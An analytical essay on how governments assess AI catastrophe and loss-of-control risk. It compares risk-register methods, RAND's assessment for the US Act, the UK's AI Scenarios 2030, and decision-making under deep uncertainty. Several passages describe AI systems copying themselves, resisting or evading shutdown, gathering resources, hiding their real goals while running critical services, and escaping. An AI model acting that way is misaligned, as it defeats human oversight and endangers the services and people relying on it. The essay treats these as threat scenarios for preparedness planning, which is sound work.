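Boyd and Wilson also objected to the risk matrix. Three of their six risks fell close together near its top right corner, although risk D had 20 times the expected deaths of risk B. This is an example of Cox's range compression. They recommended that people first agree on the type of scenario, the period and the discount rate, then rank risks numerically by expected consequence instead of using the matrix.

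### The missing catastrophes

Boyd and Wilson examined five national risk assessments, and Kevin Kohler examined nine in a report published a month before theirs. Both studies found that the assessments included few, if any, global catastrophic risks or existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). Norway's assessment mentioned in one sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but did not discuss how that would affect the world.

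Their estimates of these missing risks were deliberately cautious. They counted harm only to people alive today, applied substantial discount rates, and left out the milder, more likely versions of each catastrophe. Even so, several existential risks had higher expected losses per year than all the usual natural hazards combined. A government could therefore accept their argument without giving any weight to future generations.

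According to Kohler, the European Commission recommends that countries assess any risk, however rare, if its likely impact exceeds 0.6% of gross national income, and suggests a horizon of at least 25 to 35 years. For an economy of about £3 trillion, the threshold is £18 billion, so the hypothetical loss-of-control scenario described earlier, with £20 billion of damage, would just qualify. Officials would not need to agree on its probability before deciding to assess it.

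Boyd and Wilson answered the objection that nobody knows the probability of a global catastrophe by arguing that the same is true of many risks already in the registers. One of their examples, taken from Kohler, is a severe solar storm. The 2015 Swiss assessment put its annual chance at 1 in 80. The 2020 edition lowered this to 1 in 1,700 because a mathematical analysis had concluded that storms become less intense as time passes since the last one. Later tree-ring evidence suggested that large storms might be much more common than researchers had thought.

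| Swiss estimate | Chance per year | Chance in five years | UK likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 in 80 | 6.1% | 4 |
| 2020 | 1 in 1,700 | 0.3% | 2 |

The solar storm estimate fell by a factor of 21 in five years, but Swiss officials kept the risk in their assessment. This is good evidence that an uncertain probability is not a sufficient reason to leave AI out. The comparison is limited, though, because scientists studying solar storms disagree about how to interpret a physical record, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

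Even if governments included such risks, their impact scales might not go high enough. Boyd and Wilson tried the Swiss method in a workshop on how nuclear war and the resulting "nuclear winter" would affect a country outside the fighting. They found the top impact categories seriously inadequate. At the latest Swiss value for a death, about 135,000 deaths would reach the end of the damage axis.

### How far the ranking depends on the probability

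The UK register's pandemic scenario, with up to 840,000 deaths, can serve as a benchmark for AI. If a pandemic that severe happens once a century, the expected toll is 8,400 deaths a year. An AI catastrophe that killed all 67 million people in the country would have the same expected toll if its chance were about 1 in 8,000 a year, and would rank above the pandemic if it were any likelier.

Existing estimates could place AI above or below the pandemic. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, which Willis and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. The question had no time frame. Spread evenly over 100 years, the 5% comes to 1 in 2,000 a year, which ranks AI well above the pandemic. Over 1,000 years it comes to 1 in 20,000 a year, which ranks AI below it.

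The forecasting tournaments' estimates rank AI lower. They put the probability of an AI catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths by 2030, at 0.01% to 0.35%. If the deaths were spread evenly across the world, about 6.7 million would be in the UK, so the expected UK toll would be between 670 and 23,000, compared with 42,000 over five years for the pandemic.

These figures are too far apart to settle AI's rank, but they support including it. Even 670 expected deaths is more than the maximum possible for a risk in the UK cell for a 5–25% likelihood and 201–1,000 deaths. To leave AI out on these grounds, someone would have to argue that even the lowest tournament estimate was much too high.

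Boyd and Wilson saw the uncertainty as a reason to consult the public and a wide range of experts. They wrote that most governments consult the public very little on these assessments and that some keep parts of the process secret. They proposed a free online tool that would let people change the assumptions and see the effect. People would examine the assumptions and then the evidence before discussing priorities.

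This would work well for the discount rate and the time horizon, which are partly choices about values. A government has no special authority to decide how much a death in 2070 should count. But a public vote cannot establish how likely an AI catastrophe is. The tool could show people how strongly the ranking depends on that probability, which would at least make them wary of anyone who offers a single figure.

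### What the US law required

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of events that could seriously set back human civilisation worldwide. The first report to Congress was due within a year, with further reports every ten years.

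The Act is much more ambitious than the UK's rules. It requires expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It also requires a list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years. Officials must explain what limits their ability to assess the risk and how research could help. They have to give estimates for individual threats only where such estimates are "reasonably feasible and credible".

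The law also requires a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, including one that disables several kinds of critical infrastructure for a long time. An exercise must then test the strategy. The strategy is common-consequence planning on a much larger scale.

The ten-year cycle suits volcanoes better than AI. The first report was due by 23 December 2023, so the Act would not require a second until the end of 2033, though the agencies could update the AI part sooner.

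### Six threats in one table

RAND researchers carried out the assessment at a federally funded centre that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security, and published it in 2024. They reviewed unclassified research on six threats. The Act referred to "emerging technologies" in general, and the researchers narrowed this to AI and synthetic biology. They treated synthetic biology as a possible cause of pandemics and gave AI its own chapter.

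| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk in the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing |
| Asteroid or comet | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Geological record and observations of space | Constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Increasing |
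| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Pandemic | No overall figure | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered diseases | Increasing |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, weaker on when and where | Constant |

Readers can compare the two natural hazards directly. The chance of a supervolcano erupting within 30 years is about 0.2%, and the chance of an asteroid causing global devastation is about 0.0003%. For the other four threats, Willis and colleagues concluded that nobody could reliably assess the chance of a global catastrophe or human extinction. Without those probabilities, nobody can calculate a meaningful figure for the total risk, which was requested in the Act.

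They assessed consequences in four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability and reduced human capability, which includes losing control over one's surroundings. They argued that an event with relatively few deaths could still be catastrophic if it brought civil society to a halt. This approach covers an AI disaster in which people survive but lose power over their own affairs, which a ranking by expected deaths would leave out.

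Their lowest category for deaths is "millions or fewer", which would include even the UK's pandemic scenario. A single scale detailed enough for both national risks and global catastrophes would have to range from a rail accident to human extinction.

### Why RAND gave AI no probability

For each threat, Willis and colleagues described how a catastrophe could develop, what harm it could do and where people could intervene. They did not build their assessment around probabilities because the evidence for several of the threats was too thin, and they doubted that even careful expert elicitation would produce reliable figures for something as new as AI. They also thought comparing such different threats mainly by probability would obscure more than it clarified.

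AI also works differently from the other five threats. An asteroid causes physical damage directly, but in their view AI mostly makes other dangers worse. For example, a faulty AI system might give a military commander a false warning of enemy missiles, or a terrorist might use AI to help design a pathogen.

This complicates any ranking, because if AI contributes to a nuclear war, an assessor could count the deaths under nuclear war, AI or both. The RAND researchers partly dealt with this by making separate entries for AI's effects on existing risks and for "unaligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning a broadly capable system whose goals conflict with human ones. They charted these entries by how far the harm would spread and how good the evidence was, but not by likelihood.

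A low grade for evidence does not mean a low probability, as Willis and colleagues said. They explained that low confidence meant their understanding could easily change. But they also wrote that there was "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover could occur within 30 years, and called such scenarios thought exercises. A busy official could easily read that as a forecast that a takeover will not happen.

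They were not entirely consistent about numbers either. Their summary table includes the published estimates for nuclear war, which range from negligible to over 80%, but not the AI surveys, whose medians were between 2% and 5%. Medians don't show the disagreement within each survey, so the narrower range for AI doesn't imply better knowledge. If a very wide range was useful for nuclear war, they could have given one for AI. They also listed AI risk as "increasing" in one table, but wrote in the text that the uncertainty made any change hard to determine.

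The assessment described AI systems that might copy themselves and resist being shut down, using a 1989 paper on computer worms as a comparison. Since the agent escapes of 2026, an assessor would no longer have to rely on that analogy for the first steps toward AI taking over the world, although the escapes do not show that it could succeed.

The refusal to estimate also affected the advice on preparedness. AI was the only hazard for which Willis and colleagues called planning for response and recovery "not applicable", because a catastrophe could happen in too many undefined ways. This was too cautious, since RAND itself recommended procedures for containing loss-of-control incidents in its report for the UK government the following year.

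Boyd and Wilson's method is better for deciding what belongs on a national list, because a rough estimate can show that a risk is too large to ignore. RAND's is better for deciding what to research, because it identifies where the evidence is weakest. Neither is enough for a finance ministry to decide how to divide money between AI and pandemics. Boyd and Wilson's method would rank the two, but AI's rank would mostly reflect the probability someone chose for it.

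### Later alternatives

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) considers AI risk without relying on a single forecast. It sets out three views of AI: an overhyped "mirage", a powerful but "normal" technology, and a path to systems with "autonomous power". It recommends policies that would be useful across several possible futures. The report drew on workshops attended by more than 300 people, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause in training more powerful AI systems.

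The Federation of American Scientists' formula for risk is threat × vulnerability × consequence. AI can affect all three, by helping attackers, making systems harder to understand and leaving less time to respond. The Federation also points out that the first two can merge, because weak oversight of a powerful system could turn the system itself into a threat. Multiplying them as if they were independent would then be misleading. The Federation advises asking whether evidence will arrive "in time for policymakers to update course." This is a useful addition to RAND's grades, because weak evidence is more worrying if better evidence would come too late.

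In May 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, which introduces a more mathematical alternative called belief and plausibility. Belief is the probability that the evidence directly supports, and plausibility is the highest probability that the evidence does not rule out.

CSET illustrates the problem with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the die will land on a star is 1 in 6. Its plausibility is 4 in 6, because all three unseen sides might also have stars. An ordinary estimate between the two would not show how much of it was a guess about the unseen sides.

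An assessor could use the same method to compare AI with the UK pandemic. Suppose there is no direct evidence that AI could kill everyone in the country next year, but the assessor can rule out only probabilities above 1 in 2,000. Belief is then zero and plausibility is 1 in 2,000. The break-even point of 1 in 8,000 lies between them, so AI could rank above or below the pandemic. If better tests or safeguards brought plausibility below 1 in 8,000, the assessor could rank AI below the pandemic without settling on one probability. Experts would still have to agree on what the evidence rules out, which may be nearly as hard as agreeing on a probability.

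## Scenarios without probabilities: the UK's AI Scenarios 2030

A month before the 2026 register came out, the UK's Government Office for Science published a different approach to planning for AI. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five versions of the year 2030 and puts estimates of their likelihood "outside the scope" of the work. The AI Security Institute and DSIT helped write it for use across government, and the Cabinet Office took part in the workshops.

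The officials wanted policies that would work in several futures, and did not try to forecast one, because they argued that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". This reasoning resembles Frank Knight's, but it goes too far for AI. The officials had themselves made a judgement about likelihood when they rewrote an older scenario called "AI Disappoints", because they now thought AI was unlikely to disappoint outright.

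### Six uncertainties and five futures

Scenario planners usually start with the factors that matter most and are hardest to predict. AI Scenarios 2030 uses six: AI capability, access to the best models, security (whether AI stays under control and how well criminals can exploit it), adoption, job losses and international cooperation. It scores each from 1 to 5, where 1 and 5 are the plausible extremes for 2030.

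Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, too many to write up. The original set, in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, had five factors. Officials considered only the two ends of each scale, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 team kept this structure, separated job losses from adoption, and rewrote every scenario.

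| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Officials added the Augmented Growth scenario partly to balance the risks with more opportunities. Two other changes since 2023 affect how dangerous the set looks. Take-Off scores 1 for security, while its closest predecessor scored 4. Open Frontier's capability score fell from 3 to 1, so it now describes serious harm in a world where AI progress has slowed.

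Even a capability score of 1 means AI is substantially better than in 2026. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI writes nearly all code and completes software and hacking tasks that would take an experienced person days, but it is still weak at original ideas and open-ended work. At a score of 3, it matches an average person at most mental tasks and can do a month's work from a broad instruction. In Take-Off, where AI systems have begun to automate AI research, AI outperforms experts at almost everything.

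Loss of control occurs in scenarios at both ends of the capability scale. In Open Frontier, rogue systems cause service outages, gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down. In Take-Off, the leading AI system hides its real goals while running critical services. Including loss of control was a significant change from the government's Chronic Risks Analysis, which had left it out eleven months earlier. Officials did not have to agree on a score to include it.

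The choice of scenario matters more for accidents than for attacks, because accidents are judged over five years and attacks over two. The five scenarios differ in capability mainly because progress slows after 2028 in two of them and AI reaches much higher levels from 2029 in two others. A department scoring an AI-assisted attack in July 2026 would look ahead only to July 2028, so it could use almost the same capability assumptions whichever scenario it expected. For an accident, the choice could change the score considerably.

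### How officials test a policy

The Government Office for Science advises policy teams to consider how they would meet their objectives in each scenario. It also advises them to find where their plan fails, look for actions that help in several scenarios, and decide what to measure to tell which scenario is developing. None of the scenarios includes UK government action, which lets a team see what its own policy would add.

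Teams can also work backwards from a future they want, or test a plan against a sudden shock. One suggested shock is that the safety checks agreed by governments and AI companies fail, because nobody can test a general-purpose system in every use.

The health department has already adapted the scenarios. Its officials assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, AI specialists and others to check whether these futures were credible. The three scenarios suited the officials' main questions about how the health service would use and govern advanced AI. But a hospital's emergency planner would probably want to start with Open Frontier, which they left out, because in it rogue agents interrupt services even though AI progress has slowed.

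These exercises also lack a fixed standard for failure, so two teams could read the same scenario and disagree about whether a plan had failed. Specialists in deep uncertainty have developed more formal methods that require planners to define success in advance.

### Robust decision making and adaptive pathways

Robust decision making grew out of an argument at RAND about computer models of war. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the outcome. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The method that later emerged uses models to find which plans still work when the assumptions change.

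Planners first agree on their goals, the actions they could take and the facts they are unsure about. They then simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures and record the futures in which it misses the goals. A statistical search identifies what those failures have in common, such as rapid growth in demand combined with a slow response. The planners change the plan to deal with that weakness and run the simulations again.

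An early study of climate policy used this approach to compare a carbon tax alone with a tax combined with subsidies for clean technology. The researchers ran a model with 30 uncertain inputs for 1,611 futures, all consistent with the economic history of 1950–2000. Projected emissions for the middle of this century varied by up to a factor of ten. The tax alone did better only if clean technology spread easily or climate change did little damage. Otherwise the combination did better, and it was never much worse. The researchers could therefore recommend the combination without choosing between the emissions forecasts.

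*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) applied the method to AI, using thousands of possible futures to examine how governments could manage automation while protecting growth and limiting inequality. Emergencies involving AI agents are harder to simulate because researchers have less evidence about how an incident would spread or how much damage it would do.

Adaptive pathways also set out the order and timing of decisions. A planner might know that one flood defence will work until the sea has risen by 1 metre and a more expensive one until it has risen by 2 metres. The planner can build the first and choose a signpost, which is a measurement that shows when conditions are changing. Work on the second defence begins when the signpost reaches an agreed level, called a trigger. Dutch officials have used this approach for their delta, and British planners used similar ideas for the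 Thames Estuary. Auckland Council uses the frequency of hazards such as floods as a trigger for different or additional action.

### Three options for AI-agent incidents

An invented example shows how such a choice can work without agreed probabilities. A government is considering three ways to prepare for incidents with AI agents up to 2030. It could rely on its existing cyber plans. It could create a response team that knows how to get agents shut down and rehearses with hospitals and power companies. Or it could create that team and also pay for standby systems that would keep essential services running for months without their usual computers.

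The costs below are in billions of pounds and include the preparation and any damage that still occurs. The figure in brackets is the regret, or how much more the option costs than the cheapest option in the same future.

| Option | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing plans | 1 (0) | 20 (10) | 1 (0) | 4 (0) | 40 (20) | 20 |
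| Response team | 3 (2) | 10 (0) | 3 (2) | 5 (1) | 25 (5) | 5 |
| Standby systems | 10 (9) | 11 (1) | 10 (9) | 11 (7) | 20 (0) | 9 |

The minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the response team. The team is the cheapest option in only one of the five futures, but it is never more than £5 billion worse than the best choice.

A single best guess at the probabilities can lead to a different decision. Suppose officials give Open Frontier and Take-Off a 5% chance each and the other three futures 30% each. The average cost is then £4.8 billion for existing plans, £5.05 billion for the response team and £10.85 billion for standby systems. Officials who trusted these odds would keep the existing plans. If Take-Off then happened, they would face £15 billion more in costs than with a response team.

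They could also ask how far the odds would have to move before the decision changed. If the two dangerous futures, Open Frontier and Take-Off, are equally likely, and the other three share the remaining probability equally, the response team has the lowest average cost whenever the combined chance of the two dangerous futures is between about 12% and 77%. Experts who put that chance at 20% and 60% can therefore support the same plan.

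Minimax regret has its own weakness, because it gives so much weight to the most extreme future. If the response team's cost in Take-Off were £30 billion instead of £25 billion, its largest regret would be £10 billion, and the rule would select standby systems. The decision would then depend on a damage estimate that is as hard to check as the probability officials had avoided guessing, so they should vary the damage figures as well as the odds.

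### Signposts and the register

An adaptive version of this plan would begin with the response team and add standby systems if the danger grew. The same signposts could tell officials when to revise the register. A trigger should lead to expert review rather than set a score automatically, since AI may also have improved the defences. The triggers in this table are illustrations.

| What officials could measure | Possible trigger | What they would review |
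|---|---|---|
| Longest hacking task that agents reliably complete in tests | One working week | Attackers' capability in every cyber entry |
| Near misses per million hours of agent use | Doubles within a year | Likelihood of a loss-of-control incident |
| Hospitals relying on agents from the same company | One in three | Impact of an outage or escape |
| Agents harming an organisation outside a test | One serious case | Whether loss of control needs an acute entry |

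Under the last rule, the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 would already have prompted officials to consider moving part of the AI risk from chronic to acute.

Officials can measure capabilities without waiting for harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the length of software tasks leading models could complete with about a 50% success rate rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. The Government Office for Science also cites a slower estimate, with task length doubling every seven months. Even at that rate, models would reach tasks of about three working weeks by the start of 2028.

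This is hard to reconcile with Slow Burn and Open Frontier, in which progress slows only after 2028 but in 2030 AI is still doing software tasks measured in days. Both descriptions could be right if officials had in mind tasks that AI completes reliably, not half the time. Still, test results in 2027 could make these versions of a slowdown much less plausible. The Government Office for Science cautions that METR's tests cover structured tasks, so success in them doesn't show that AI could work as independently elsewhere.

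Some disagreements about AI's economic effects can also be tested. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) traces the gap between forecasts of stagnation and explosive growth to three assumptions, each with predictions people can already check. Officials could look for similarly testable assumptions behind disputes about loss of control, such as whether AI agents can obtain computing power without human help.

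Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability triggers, which are thresholds at which they must strengthen their safeguards. But each company applies its own, usually to one type of danger at a time. Mengesha proposes a registry, partly modelled on risk registers, in which companies, infrastructure operators and public agencies would file plans for what they would do if particular events occurred. A hospital planner could then see whether a cloud company planned to cut off an escaped AI agent's servers or wait for the government to act.

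### False alarms and late warnings

Mengesha points out that a trigger's false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed.

Serious incidents are a poor signpost while they are rare. Suppose a country averages two serious AI-agent incidents a year, and officials will review the register if they count five or more in a year. Assuming incidents occur independently, there is about a 5% chance of a false alarm in any year. If the underlying rate doubles to four, there is a 63% chance that the count will stay below five that year and officials will miss the increase. Lowering the trigger to four incidents reduces the chance of a miss to 43% but raises that of a false alarm to 14%.

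Near misses would make a doubling easier to detect because they are more common. If they are ten times as common, the normal count is 20 a year and a doubling takes it to 40. A trigger of 30 would give a false alarm about 2% of the time and miss a doubling about 4% of the time. This strengthens the case for the near-miss reporting that the Cabinet Office said it would consider in October 2026, as long as officials adjust the counts for changes in the number of agents in use and for improvements in reporting.

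The time needed to respond is a bigger problem. Suppose standby systems take three years to build, and the response team can no longer cope once agents can reliably carry out a month-long hacking operation. The AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks agents can complete was doubling every five months. At that rate, it would increase about 150-fold in three years. Construction would therefore have to start when agents could manage tasks of about one hour, a level that leading models have almost certainly passed.

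Sea level changes slowly enough for planners to wait for a signal and then build. Planners for AI may have to start slow projects before the evidence is clear, and use triggers only for measures they can take quickly. For example, Parliament could pass emergency powers in advance and specify what evidence ministers would need before using them.

### Budgets, hidden odds and missing futures

A finance minister could object that the best of three AI options may still be worse value than flood defences, and that comparing the two requires a probability. But a range may be enough. If the team is worth funding at any probability above 12%, the minister does not need to know whether it is 20% or 60%. If estimates fall on both sides of 12%, the minister still has to decide which estimates to believe.

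Readers can also supply their own probabilities when the scenarios leave them out. The health department took highly capable AI as its starting point, setting aside both futures in which progress slows, though it did not publish odds for them. Other readers may assume that the five futures are equally likely, which would give Open Frontier and Take-Off a combined chance of 40% only because officials wrote five scenarios and made two of them especially dangerous. Policy teams could write down their own odds after a workshop and check whether different odds would change their decision.

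The set may also omit the future that happens. Take-Off is the only scenario with a capability score above 3, and it has the lowest security score, so teams cannot use the set to test how a policy would perform if AI far surpassed human experts and remained under control. AI also improves substantially in all five scenarios, so none shows progress stalling. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), these range from a plateau to accelerated progress, and the OECD found that current evidence could not rule out any of them.

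The Government Office for Science partly answers this by saying that the real future will probably mix elements of several scenarios and may move from one to another. A plan that works in all five scenarios is also more likely to cope with one outside the set than a plan written for a single forecast. The office's shock exercises can cover some of the remaining gaps if participants think of the right shocks.

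Simulation could search more widely. The climate study used a computer to look for futures that would overturn its conclusion and found none. A similar search for AI would be less reassuring because it could cover only the mechanisms its designers had included. Officials could still vary the factors they can describe, such as how fast an agent copies itself, how many companies must cooperate to stop it, and how long a hospital can work without its computers. They would then learn which factor most affects whether the response team can cope, and could measure it first.
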